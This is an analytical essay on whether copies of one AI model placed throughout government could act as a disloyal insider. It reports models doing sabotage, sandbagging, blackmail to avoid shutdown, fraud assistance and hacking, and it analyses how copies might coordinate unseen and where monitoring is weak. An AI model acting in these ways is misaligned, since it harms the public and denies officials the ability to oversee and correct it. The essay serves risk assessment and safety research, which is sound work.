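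It is also hard to tell which systems only make recommendations and which act without review. Agencies report a working human failsafe for 37 of the 445 high-impact systems and are setting one up for 81 more, but they left the field blank for 317, which may still have good safeguards. At least one system appears to act by itself, a Department of Veterans Affairs network security product that detects unusual behaviour and has "Automated Enforcement" in its title. Such products can cut a device off from the network, which is real authority, but this is a specialised tool with a narrow job.

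The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop. A model's assessment of a missile launch or a foreign leader matters more than most benefits decisions, and the public has the least information about posts where such assessments are made.

### Britain, Albania and the Emirates

The British government also works with several AI companies rather than one, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. Its own toolkit, Humphrey, helps officials sort replies to public consultations, search parliamentary debates and take minutes. In a government trial of Copilot in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, mostly on drafting and summaries. All of these tools assist officials, and government guidance asks departments to keep meaningful human control.

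British law nonetheless permits decisions without review in one very large field, welfare benefits. The Social Security Act 1998 lets "a computer" make these decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament had in mind conventional programs that apply fixed rules, and it is an open question whether the same words would cover a language model. If they do, a government might be able to give a model this authority by changing suppliers, without passing a new law.

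In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella is a virtual assistant that the state's information agency built with Microsoft, and until then it had helped citizens obtain documents from a government website. Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass to Diella step by step, which would make them free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a person. If ministries do hand over their tenders, Diella will reach the top level of authority, but at only one post.

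The United Arab Emirates has a plan much closer to putting one model at every post. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of federal bodies and state companies as an advisory member from January 2026. The same system, perhaps even in the same configuration, would then serve at the top of every federal institution. Its formal role is only to advise, but it would have an adviser's power over the information that reaches all of these boards at once.

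### Changing suppliers

In early 2026 the US government tried to remove Anthropic's models from every government post. The company had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, and the administration told civilian agencies to stop using them too. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless".

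The episode offers evidence both for and against the insider argument. Ministers evidently can order a model out of the administration for their own reasons, and the state's daily work did not depend on it so heavily as to make that unthinkable. But according to April press reports that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Each exclusion also leaves fewer suppliers, so a government that bars enough companies could end up with one model without choosing to.

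GSA has since made it easier to drop a model. Its AI contract clause, mandatory since 19 October 2026, covers chatbots, agents and office software that contains a language model. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor terms, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government may suspend a model at any time and run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. If it ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor is liable for the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. Will describes these terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

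The clause gives agencies less help in learning which model they have. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased, weakens its safety limits, or lowers its performance or truthfulness. A vendor need not report replacing one version with another it believes is better, so several agencies could move to the same weights on the same day without being notified.

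The government could also make different vendors' models more alike. The clause asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration with a political agenda could still use this wording to "force the hand of a vendor". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Anex-Ries considers the final text much safer than the drafts. If officials did press every vendor for the same slant, buying from several would provide less variety than it appears to.

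### How much of the premise holds

The table places the main deployments on both scales, as far as public information allows.

| Deployment | What the posts share | Highest known authority |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil until August 2026 | Model family (Gemini) | Mostly assistance |
| GenAI.mil since then | A platform with three families; many agents probably share a version | Mostly assistance; the agents' powers are unclear |
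| Models on classified US networks | Not public | Recommendation, reportedly including targets |
| ChatGPT under OneGov | Vendor and family, often perhaps version | Mostly assistance |
| Network security at Veterans Affairs | One specialised product | Apparently action without review |
| British civil service tools | Little; several vendors | Assistance |
| Diella in Albania | One system at one post | Action on tenders, announced as a goal |
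| National AI System in the Emirates | One system on many boards | Advice |

No government is known to have one model with real authority across the state. But a few model families from a few American companies now assist a large part of the US government, and for most of 2026 a single family served the entire US military. The models that millions of officials use mostly draft and summarise, while the known systems that act without review tend to be narrow tools with one task.

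A misaligned model that only assists officials would still have some influence over what they know. But an official who reads a summary can also open the original file, and a colleague with another vendor's tool may get a different summary. The uncoordinated version of the argument, in which a shared bias adds up, can begin with models that only assist. The coordinated version requires copies that can take actions, such as suspending an auditor's credential, and few governments have given a general-purpose model powers like that.

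The premise seems more likely to come true because widely used models gain authority than because a government decides to buy only one. Vendors are turning chatbots into agents, and Pentagon staff built 100,000 of them within months of the platform's launch. Officials who might have checked the output are also leaving. After staff cuts, an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency could then go from using AI to assist staff to letting it act without review, on a platform everyone already uses, and no minister would have to approve a new system.

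Limited computing capacity gives governments a reason to use several models instead of one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that computing capacity was running short and that the department should match the size of each model to its task. A government that followed this advice would run many smaller models and keep the largest for the hardest work. It would still have to decide which models may send a letter, release a payment or close an account before anyone has read the file. The published user counts don't show which models are allowed to do this.

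## If one copy is misaligned, are all of them?

Suppose a government does put one version of a model in a thousand posts, and an official catches one copy doing something nobody intended. In a sense every other copy has the same flaw, because they all run on the same weights. But a copy's behaviour also depends on its context, and no two offices give a model the same instructions and files. The insider argument's second premise, that the copies share the model's misalignment, is therefore a claim about the extent to which a flaw seen in one office would also appear in the others.

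### Hubinger, Shah and the word "alike"

In 2020, Evan Hubinger argued that if the first advanced AI system was misaligned, the others of its period probably would be too, including those of competing developers. Hubinger expected the systems to have much the same structure, and in many cases nearly the same weights, because organisations tend to copy what others have done even after it has shown safety problems.

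Hubinger also expected misaligned systems with a common aim to *defect* all at once or not at all. An AI system defects when it abandons the work people gave it and acts on aims of its own. A lone misaligned system might have to defect before it was ready, because a rival could act first or its developer could replace it with a system that had other aims. Everyone would then learn of the danger from its failed attempt. Systems with a common aim have less reason to hurry, since a replacement would probably share that aim.

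Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that people should never call AI systems alike without saying in what respect. Shah expected them to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data, and cited GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, which developers were fine-tuning for different tasks. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, as Shah thought, a system in one job could be safe while a related system in another job was not. Shah still expected most systems to end up alike in alignment, because people would work to make them safe.

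Identical systems can also have conflicting interests because, as Shah argued, they may have *indexical* preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. Two copies of a model that each want more money for "my ministry" have identically worded preferences but compete for the same budget. Humans have very similar brains and still often fail to cooperate. Shah also saw no reason why misaligned systems should all have the same wrong goal, and expected some to deceive people for modest gains, such as a company's money, long before any could take over the world.

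Hubinger conceded that fine-tuning matters, but only up to a point. In Hubinger's view, a system general enough to do every job needs only a prompt or a little fine-tuning to direct it to the job at hand, and this does not change whether the system is really trying to do that job or is after something else. When Shah asked whether this was already true of GPT-3, Hubinger answered that a system would first have to pursue an objective of its own fairly coherently, but was unsure. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have indexical preferences to the extent that they served users who had them, but still expected the systems to differ from one another far less than people do.

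Since then, people have mostly adapted models the way Hubinger expected. An office that wants a specialised tool now usually writes instructions for a general model, which is how staff on a platform like GenAI.mil can build agents without training anything. Shah's view of the effects of fine-tuning has held up better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats nearly every newly fine-tuned model as needing a new alignment audit, because small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's alignment significantly.

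Anthropic ran a short audit of this kind on Claude Gov, a version of its Sonnet 4.5 model lightly fine-tuned to refuse less often in classified government work. Claude Gov went along with apparent misuse considerably more often than the ordinary model, including some kinds of request that Anthropic had not meant to allow. It differed little or not at all on measures of deception and sabotage. A similar change to the larger Opus 4.6 produced modest rises in deception and self-preservation, though both stayed within the low range of other recent models. So an agency that fine-tunes its own version may change some traits by accident, but it probably should not count on having removed a deeper flaw in the original model.

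The four agencies in the invented country have not fine-tuned their tools, so the tools all have the same weights and Shah's first objection does not apply here. The objections about conflicting interests and the shape of the misaligned goal still apply.

### A thousand officials and a thousand copies

Whether disloyalty arises in each post independently or in all of them at once matters a good deal, even when the average number of disloyal posts is the same. To use invented figures, if each of 1,000 human officials has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the expected number of disloyal posts is ten. If 1,000 copies of one model fill the same posts, and the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned everywhere, the expected number is also ten, but it comes from a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of all 1,000.

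The number of disloyal officials will usually fall between four and sixteen. The chance that more than half are disloyal is so small that it has over 700 zeros after the decimal point. The number of disloyal copies will almost never be near ten, because there is a 99% chance that none is disloyal and a 1% chance that all of them are.

Many administrative safeguards assume that one official's disloyalty doesn't make another's more likely. If each official has a one in 100 chance of being disloyal, and a payment needs signatures from two officials picked at random, the chance that both are disloyal is about one in 10,000. A third signature lowers it to about one in a million. If the signatories are copies of one model with the same one in 100 chance of being disloyal, the chance stays at one in 100 however many of them sign, because whatever made the first copy disloyal has made the others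 disloyal too.

A flaw that appears only under some trigger lies between these cases. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of such a flaw, and the trigger occurs at 100 of the 1,000 posts. The expected number of affected posts is again ten (0.1 × 100). But the flaw would appear only at posts that share the trigger, and those might be all the offices that review contracts for AI.

| Who holds the 1,000 posts | Expected disloyal posts | Chance that none is disloyal | Chance that more than half are |
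|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, each with an independent 1% chance | 10 | 0.004% | Practically nil |
| Copies of a model with a 1% chance of being misaligned everywhere | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Copies of a model with a 10% chance of a flaw that 100 posts trigger | 10 | 90% | Nil |

The comparison makes human officials look slightly safer than they are, because the first row treats their disloyalty as independent. Officials recruit one another, share grievances and, like Singh's coup officers, change sides when they expect their colleagues to. In a real civil service, many officials are therefore more likely to be disloyal at once than in the first row.

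It also leaves out that copies are easier to vet. A security office cannot put each of 1,000 officials through 10,000 simulated temptations, but a developer can do that to a model once and learn something about every post. If testing cut the model's chance of being misaligned from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of disloyal posts would fall from ten to one. Investigators who catch one disloyal official learn little about the other 999, but if they catch a copy that is misaligned everywhere, they know that all the others are misaligned too. They still have to work out whether the copy is misaligned everywhere or only in that office, and they would respond very differently in the two cases.

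### One aim everywhere, or a flaw with a trigger

In his reply to Shah, Hubinger assumed that a general system either tries to do its tasks or pursues some other goal. Many known flaws in current models fit neither description well. Anthropic found two recurring problems when it investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. These dispositions look more like bad habits than a plan, and separate copies can show them without any contact with each other.

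The habits also depend on the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work and overselling of results. Its author expects to see more of both than most users do, from often giving models tasks that are very difficult or whose results are hard to check. Much government work is also like this. Officials can't test a policy memo by running it, as programmers can with code.

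Anthropic's February report also distinguishes coherent from context-dependent misalignment by whether the model consistently hides its goal. A coherently misaligned model would take opportunities to keep its goal from being discovered, as well as to advance it. For instance, it might slightly misreport research results over a long period until its developer trusted a safeguard that the model could later exploit. A model with context-dependent misalignment neither advances nor hides its dangerous goal outside the situations that trigger the misalignment.

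The insider argument depends heavily on whether the flaw is context-dependent. Suppose the procurement copy in the invented country favours a supplier only when a bid mentions AI. All four copies may have this flaw in their weights, but the other three would behave as if they did not. Nothing would lead the identity copy to suspend the auditor who asks about the favouritism, and the copy that briefs ministers would report the scandal like any other.

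Anthropic argued for three reasons that Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, was very unlikely to be coherently misaligned. Companies and agencies had used similar earlier models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, without seeing the warning signs that a coherent hidden goal would probably have produced. Anthropic also found no such goal when it tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, studied its internals and monitored its trial use. And Opus 4.6 did not seem capable of hiding one from such an assessment.

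Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately tried to produce misaligned models support this to some degree. One model behaved badly in some settings but not others, which fit a general tendency to misbehave better than it fit a goal. Models that Anthropic had trained to lie about certain information usually admitted it under questioning. Researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent hidden objective, and then another intensive round to stop it from readily confessing. All these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, so they provide limited evidence about it or its successors.

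Anthropic made a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment. Tests can rule it out only in the situations they cover, so the company assumed it might have missed rare forms, including some in settings that matter. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four new failures of leading models acting as agents, in which the models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. The year before, the same line of research had reported models that would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown.

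Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that the second premise is weak in the form the coordinated version needs and fairly strong in the form the uncoordinated version needs. However, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of a later report by the company, that the triggering context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a position from which it stands to gain a lot. Such a flaw would be context-dependent by definition, but it would be absent from every test and present at every powerful post, just as it would be with a patient, coherently misaligned model. The distinction between context-dependent and coherent misalignment is therefore useful only for triggers that have little to do with testing or power.

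### Anthropic's estimate for governments

Anthropic applied these ideas to the state in a section of the February report titled "Decision sabotage within major governments". In *decision sabotage*, a model that can shape much of the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses that influence to push government action towards its own advantage or some other peculiar interest. Anthropic believed that a substantial share of the total risk of catastrophic sabotage lay within Anthropic itself, where its models get the most power earliest. It also believed that governments account for a large majority of the risk outside leading AI developers.

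The company rated this pathway as high in frequency and moderate in complexity. To change an important decision, a model would have to select what it shows ministers and their advisers in many separate interactions without making the slant obvious. Three factors make this less likely.

| Mitigating factor | Strength, in Anthropic's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of consistent propensity | Strong | Tests found no goal that would lead the model to do this often and in many contexts |
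| Restricted affordances (what the model's position lets it do) | Moderate | Governments adopt new technology cautiously, and AI lacked a reputation for being highly reliable |
| Monitoring | Weak | Anthropic sees little of what governments do with its models, though officials might notice clumsy or odd advice |

The argument depends almost entirely on the first factor, which Anthropic considered "largely sufficient" to rule out the risk. The more often a model has to misbehave in unrelated contexts, the more likely it is that a consistent goal is causing the misbehavior, and the assessment had found no such goal. This is a good argument against the coordinated version of the risk, because a goal strong enough to slant hundreds of briefings in different ministries ought to have shown up somewhere in a broad set of tests.

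It is less convincing against the uncoordinated version, because a model can slant its work often without having a goal if the trigger is common. A model that tends to oversell whatever is hard to check would do so in every ministry that writes policy memos. Anthropic's direct evidence on government settings was also thin, consisting of a few "very lightweight assessments" in which the model managed information for a simulated government. Anthropic added that its limited view of real government use made it harder to test for backdoors planted by an adversary.

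In its February report, Anthropic also expected that if one copy came across something that made it misaligned, the misalignment would have trouble spreading. The copy would have to pass the trigger to hundreds of others through plain-text channels that staff or monitors can read, and somebody would probably notice within days. This argument is weaker for a government, where every copy may encounter the trigger independently. For example, the trigger could be a war, an election or a new statute, which every ministry would learn about in the normal course of its work.

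METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the pilot version of Anthropic's case, in which Anthropic (2025) had already listed decision sabotage in governments as the last of nine pathways. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, a separate document with nearly the same content as the sabotage section of the February report. According to that review, the case combines mitigating factors for each pathway with four general claims about the model that weigh against every pathway. The general claims matter most for the government pathway, because its only strong mitigating factor is those same claims applied to a ministry.

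METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains its sharpest finding, that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research. The reviewers had seen some unpublished material. They were not judging the government pathway, but their finding is a reason to treat a developer's "very low" as an opinion with arguments for it, and the arguments on government are among the shortest in the report.

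Restricted affordances has held up worst of the three factors. Anthropic expected governments, especially legislatures, to adopt AI slowly. Since then, the Pentagon alone has put more than a million people on one AI platform. In September, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found cases of state surveillance using its models. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, said that single government employees or contractors were automating work that once took teams of analysts. They had not needed Anthropic's most powerful models.

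One case shows how quickly a cautious institution can change. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. At that rate, the staff cannot be reading much of the underlying material, so the assistant probably shapes most of what their superiors learn. The unit is far from the top of the Chinese state, but however carefully a developer expects its government customers to behave, it can't assume the same of governments that misuse its model.

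In February, Anthropic listed discoveries that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including credible evidence that any system based on a language model could heavily influence high-stakes decisions in a major government that also uses Claude. The United States is such a government. Anthropic has supported its military since June 2024 and was the first leading developer with models on its classified networks. Press reports of models ranking targets during live operations come close to meeting the condition. Many more officials use AI to draft and summarise, but this use does not clearly meet it, because nobody has measured how much the drafts change decisions. "Moderate" now looks like a generous rating for this factor, though it would be going too far to say the factor no longer applies.

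Anthropic's August 2026 report also raised its rating of the overall risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The same report restored a separate heading for the government pathway, "Undermining decisions within major governments", which an April update on the model Claude Mythos Preview had left out.

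The August report also changed the terms. It asks how *pervasive* misalignment is, meaning whether it occurs over a broad enough range of inputs to show up in training or testing, and treats coherence as a separate matter. It then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

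expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence. It argues that use outside the company is probably lower in volume and more conservative, which is a more general version of the earlier factor of restricted affordances. In government, Anthropic can do least about the last term of the formula, because it has few ways to spot or stop the harm. Its estimate therefore depends on the first two terms, and the second grows whenever a ministry gives a model more to do.

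Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, but he finds the evidence on context-dependent misalignment weak, "mostly 'our experience suggests this'", and would be inclined to call the overall risk medium. His best evidence is an episode from Anthropic's own testing. In 141,006 test runs a model had unintended access to the open internet, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This late discovery weakens the inference that misalignment is absent because nobody has seen it, and the strong factor for governments depends on that inference.

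### Worse work on one kind of task

Without coordinating, copies of a model could all be disposed to do worse work than they are capable of on one kind of task. Researchers call this *sandbagging* when it is deliberate. In February Anthropic listed it first among its eight pathways to catastrophe. If the company relied heavily enough on a model for safety research, the model could hold that research back by writing buggy code, exploring unpromising ideas or offering false conclusions. Each act would be simple, but the model would have to do this very often without its results looking suspiciously worse than its other work.

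Anthropic saw no evidence of sandbagging by Opus 4.6 that would have changed its safety decisions, but it rated monitoring as only a weak defence. A model that regularly meant to underperform would probably mention this in its written reasoning often enough for someone to catch it. But if the motive and the method are both obvious from the task, the model might underperform without reasoning about it. Mowshowitz expects people to catch conscious sandbagging over time, but thinks sandbagging that comes from a lack of motivation is harder to catch. He thinks this second kind clearly exists to some extent, but doubts its effects are large enough yet to be a serious problem.

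If the description of a task were enough to lower the quality of a model's work, copies with the same weights would share that tendency in any office where such a task came up. The effects could add up across offices without any copy knowing that others existed.

In a government, the trigger might be a policy that the model has doubts about. Suppose the invented country passes a strict law on deporting failed asylum seekers, and the copies that prepare the cases do slightly worse work on them than on other files. They sometimes miss a document or report a technical problem. Each failure looks ordinary, and officials have no reason to compare their cases with those of other offices. After a year, the law has led to far fewer deportations than parliament intended, and ministers blame the software or the staff. Some readers may like that outcome, but the same thing could happen to a law they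 support.

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 still showed a related but more dramatic behaviour, though very rarely, when it blew the whistle or committed sabotage on moral grounds. The company advised caution about giving the model wide freedom in settings that could look like extreme, systematic misconduct by a trusted organisation. Prisons, border agencies and intelligence services can all look like that in a case file, even when they act within the law, and a copy that sees one file at a time would struggle to tell the difference.

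The deportation case is invented, and a simple benefits claim may give a model less room to underperform than research does. A model that holds back because it has doubts about a task is also not necessarily trying to gain power, and copies in other jobs would have no reason to protect it. But this kind of underperformance would be hard to detect. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging from unusually poor results in one area of research, because the areas differ so much in difficulty. A ministry comparing its deportation files with its pension files would have the same problem, so it could miss a modest tendency to underperform.

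## Could separate copies act together?

The copies that weakened the deportation law shared a disposition but never acted together. The uncoordinated version of the argument requires only a shared disposition of this kind, so a government would not reduce the effect by cutting every connection between its AI tools.

A shared disposition can make separate copies look as if they are conspiring. If copies that default to inaction all stopped work within an hour of a constitutional crisis, people would reasonably suspect a plan, even though each copy had followed its own default without coordinating with the others.

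Coordinated action requires more of the copies, because some acts are worth taking only if other copies take them too. For example, a clerk can release a single withheld payment file within hours, but if sixty copies withhold files on the same morning, pensions go unpaid and staff don't know where to start.

### A game with a threshold

Suppose *n* copies hold posts, and each can either act or carry on with its work. Acting serves their shared aim only if at least *k* of them do it. If fewer do, the attempt fails, officials investigate, and the copies that acted lose their posts. A copy therefore does best to act if it expects enough others to act, and otherwise to carry on working. Officers in a coup face a similar choice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models in a related game, notes that threshold games have many equilibria, or stable outcomes, so the payoffs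 alone don't determine what the players will do.

Suppose an attempt succeeds only if at least 60 of 100 copies act, and each copy acts with a probability of one half. If the copies choose independently, an average of 50 will act, with a standard deviation of 5 (√(100 × ½ × ½)). The threshold of 60 is two standard deviations above that average, so the attempt succeeds only about 3% of the time. If the copies always make the same choice, so that either all of them act or none do, it succeeds 50% of the time.

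Independent copies fail 97% of the time, and each failure exposes about fifty of them. Copies that match perfectly either all act or all do nothing, so there is never a failed attempt for officials to discover. Hubinger expected the same in 2020 of misaligned systems with a common aim.

The advantage depends on how inclined each copy is to act in the first place.

| Chance that each copy acts | Success if they choose independently | Success if they match perfectly |
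|---|---|---|
| 40% | Under 0.01% | 40% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 70% | 99% | 70% |

In the last row, matching makes success less likely. If every copy has a strong enough tendency to act, enough of them will act without coordinating. Coordination matters for acts that a copy would be unlikely to take alone, which probably include most acts that could get it removed from its post.

Even partial matching helps a good deal. If a shared coin toss decides for all the copies half the time, and each copy tosses its own coin the other half, the attempt succeeds about 26% of the time (½ × 50% + ½ × 3%). But a cautious copy would weigh its chances before acting. If failure would be nine times as bad for it as success would be good, it should act only if it is at least 90% sure that enough others will. It therefore needs some reason to expect the others to choose as it does.

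### Why copies might choose alike

Two people who cannot talk each name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that people do much better because many of them settle on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*, which stand out to everyone for reasons other than the size of the prize.

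Two players can even do better by choosing a smaller prize if it is a focal point. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives the example of ten levers, nine marked 1 and one marked 0.9. Two strangers earn the amount on a lever only if both pull it. If each pulls one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd one out, they earn 0.9 every time.

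Copies of one model may match without looking for a focal point, since the same weights tend to give the same answer to the same question. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated this tendency from deliberate matching. They asked people and 16 language models to name, for instance, a letter or a city. Some players only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward for matching another player of the same kind. Even when matching earned nothing, all 16 models matched their own copies more often than people matched each other. When matching earned a reward, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%.

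A copy might also reason that other copies will choose as it does because they are alike. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who is certain that the other will make the same choice can ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently, and so cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. Evidential decision theory supports it because it treats a choice as evidence about what others will do, while causal decision theory rejects it because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

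Models differ on this, as philosophers do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, then went back to defecting at higher levels. The models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff, so they didn't need to care about their copies to cooperate with them.

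Two of the results make this a weaker basis for a conspiracy than it first seems. Cooperation became very hard to get with more than two players, and the theoretical guarantee also weakens as players are added. Suppose each of *n* players believes that every other player would copy a change of plan with probability *b*. Kundu and colleagues prove that a stable outcome then falls short of the best common plan by at most 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range of possible payoffs. If *b* = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% for two players, but it could be as much as 99.4% for 100. In some games, including the prisoner's dilemma, any *b* above one half is enough, but a group of copies could not assume that it was in such a game.

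The same paper counts two AI systems as exact copies only if they share both weights and instructions. By that standard, the benefits copy and the procurement copy in the invented country are closely related but not exact copies.

### How well models match in practice

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players either picked freely, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to choose the same option as the partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores 1. On a five-option question, a score of 2.5 means two players match half the time.

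| Place and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest when nobody is asked to match answers, and people catch up once they try to match. When the study pooled the Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's open-weight ones, people did clearly better than the models in Nottingham. When asked to match on a list of prizes, nearly all the people chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. On a list of years that included 2000, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

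A second game mixed cooperation with competition. Two players each decide which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree on a disk, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B left few disks in dispute. When it was paired with recorded human play, the two sides scored about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two humans.

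More reasoning did not help the models in either game. In the matching game, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on a shuffled list. Two copies that do this will match if they see the same list in the same order, but copies in separate government offices would not have the same list.

The experiments also give the models much of the information that a group of misaligned copies would have to find out for themselves. Each model learns from the prompt what its options are, that it has a partner, and that matching the partner's choice is rewarded. A copy working in a benefits office would not find this information in a claimant's file.

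The evidence on covert coordination is also mixed. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) found that isolated instances coordinate better with copies of their own model than with other models, but that most do much worse under restrictions.

### The aim, the moment and the role

To act together, copies must each know what the others are trying to achieve, when they will act and what their own part is. Each must also have reason to think that the others know these things and expect it to know them. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*. Coup plotters create it among officers by broadcasting on the radio, because each officer knows that the others have heard the broadcast too. Identical weights give copies the same tendencies, but no copy can see what is in another's context.

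Hubinger's *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024) treats planning and consistency as separate abilities. A model may be able to devise a good plan but not carry it out, because every copy must follow a large plan in a different situation. The copies could send each other messages, or each could know what plan the model would follow. Either way, each copy has to recognise its role in the plan.

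Hubinger also sketched a test of this ability, modelled on a military war game. One instance writes a strategy, and all the other copies receive the same text. They may not then consult the instance that wrote it or each other unless they find a way around the rules. Each copy has to work out which one it is and what it should do under the plan. Hubinger wanted the test to be hard enough that most unprepared human teams would fail but some well-prepared ones would succeed. Unlike the copies in this test, copies in a real administration would start without a written plan.

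*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) suggests that different contexts could easily lead copies to make different choices. The study gave 82 models a threshold game, with 20 separate trials of each prompt and no communication between instances. Option A is always safe. Option B saves everyone if at least half the players choose it, but otherwise everyone who chose it dies. One prompt describes the choice in terms of the player's own survival, and the other in terms of what happens to the group. The payoffs are the same, yet instances chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second.

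Mistral's models never chose B with the first wording and always chose it with the second. They agreed almost perfectly when they all read the same wording, but would have split in half if half of them had read each one. If 100 players chose B at the average rates for all 82 models, and half read each wording, B would get about 37 votes, well short of the threshold. Case files in two ministries differ much more than these two prompts do.

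That result is a little less reassuring than it looks, because an instance in this experiment gains nothing by choosing B and so has no strong aim to counteract the effect of the wording. A coherently misaligned model would pursue its aim in every file it handled, and might not be swayed by differences in wording that affect a model with no stake in the answer.

### When the copies must do different things

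Many plans require a division of labour, and the copies' similarity makes that harder. Ballestero and colleagues also rewarded players for giving different answers. People gave the same answer only 4% of the time, compared with 27% for copies of one model. The models often identified the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure, but they still picked the same thing.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten agents a task that they could rarely solve by all doing the same thing. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know the size of their group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 73, the total is too low when all ten agents say 7 and too high when they all say 8. Identical agents can alternate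 between the two forever, but they would reach the target if, for example, seven of them said 7 and three said 8.

Riedl ran the game in three conditions. In the first, groups had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The table shows the share of groups that reached the target.

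| Model | Rules only | With personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

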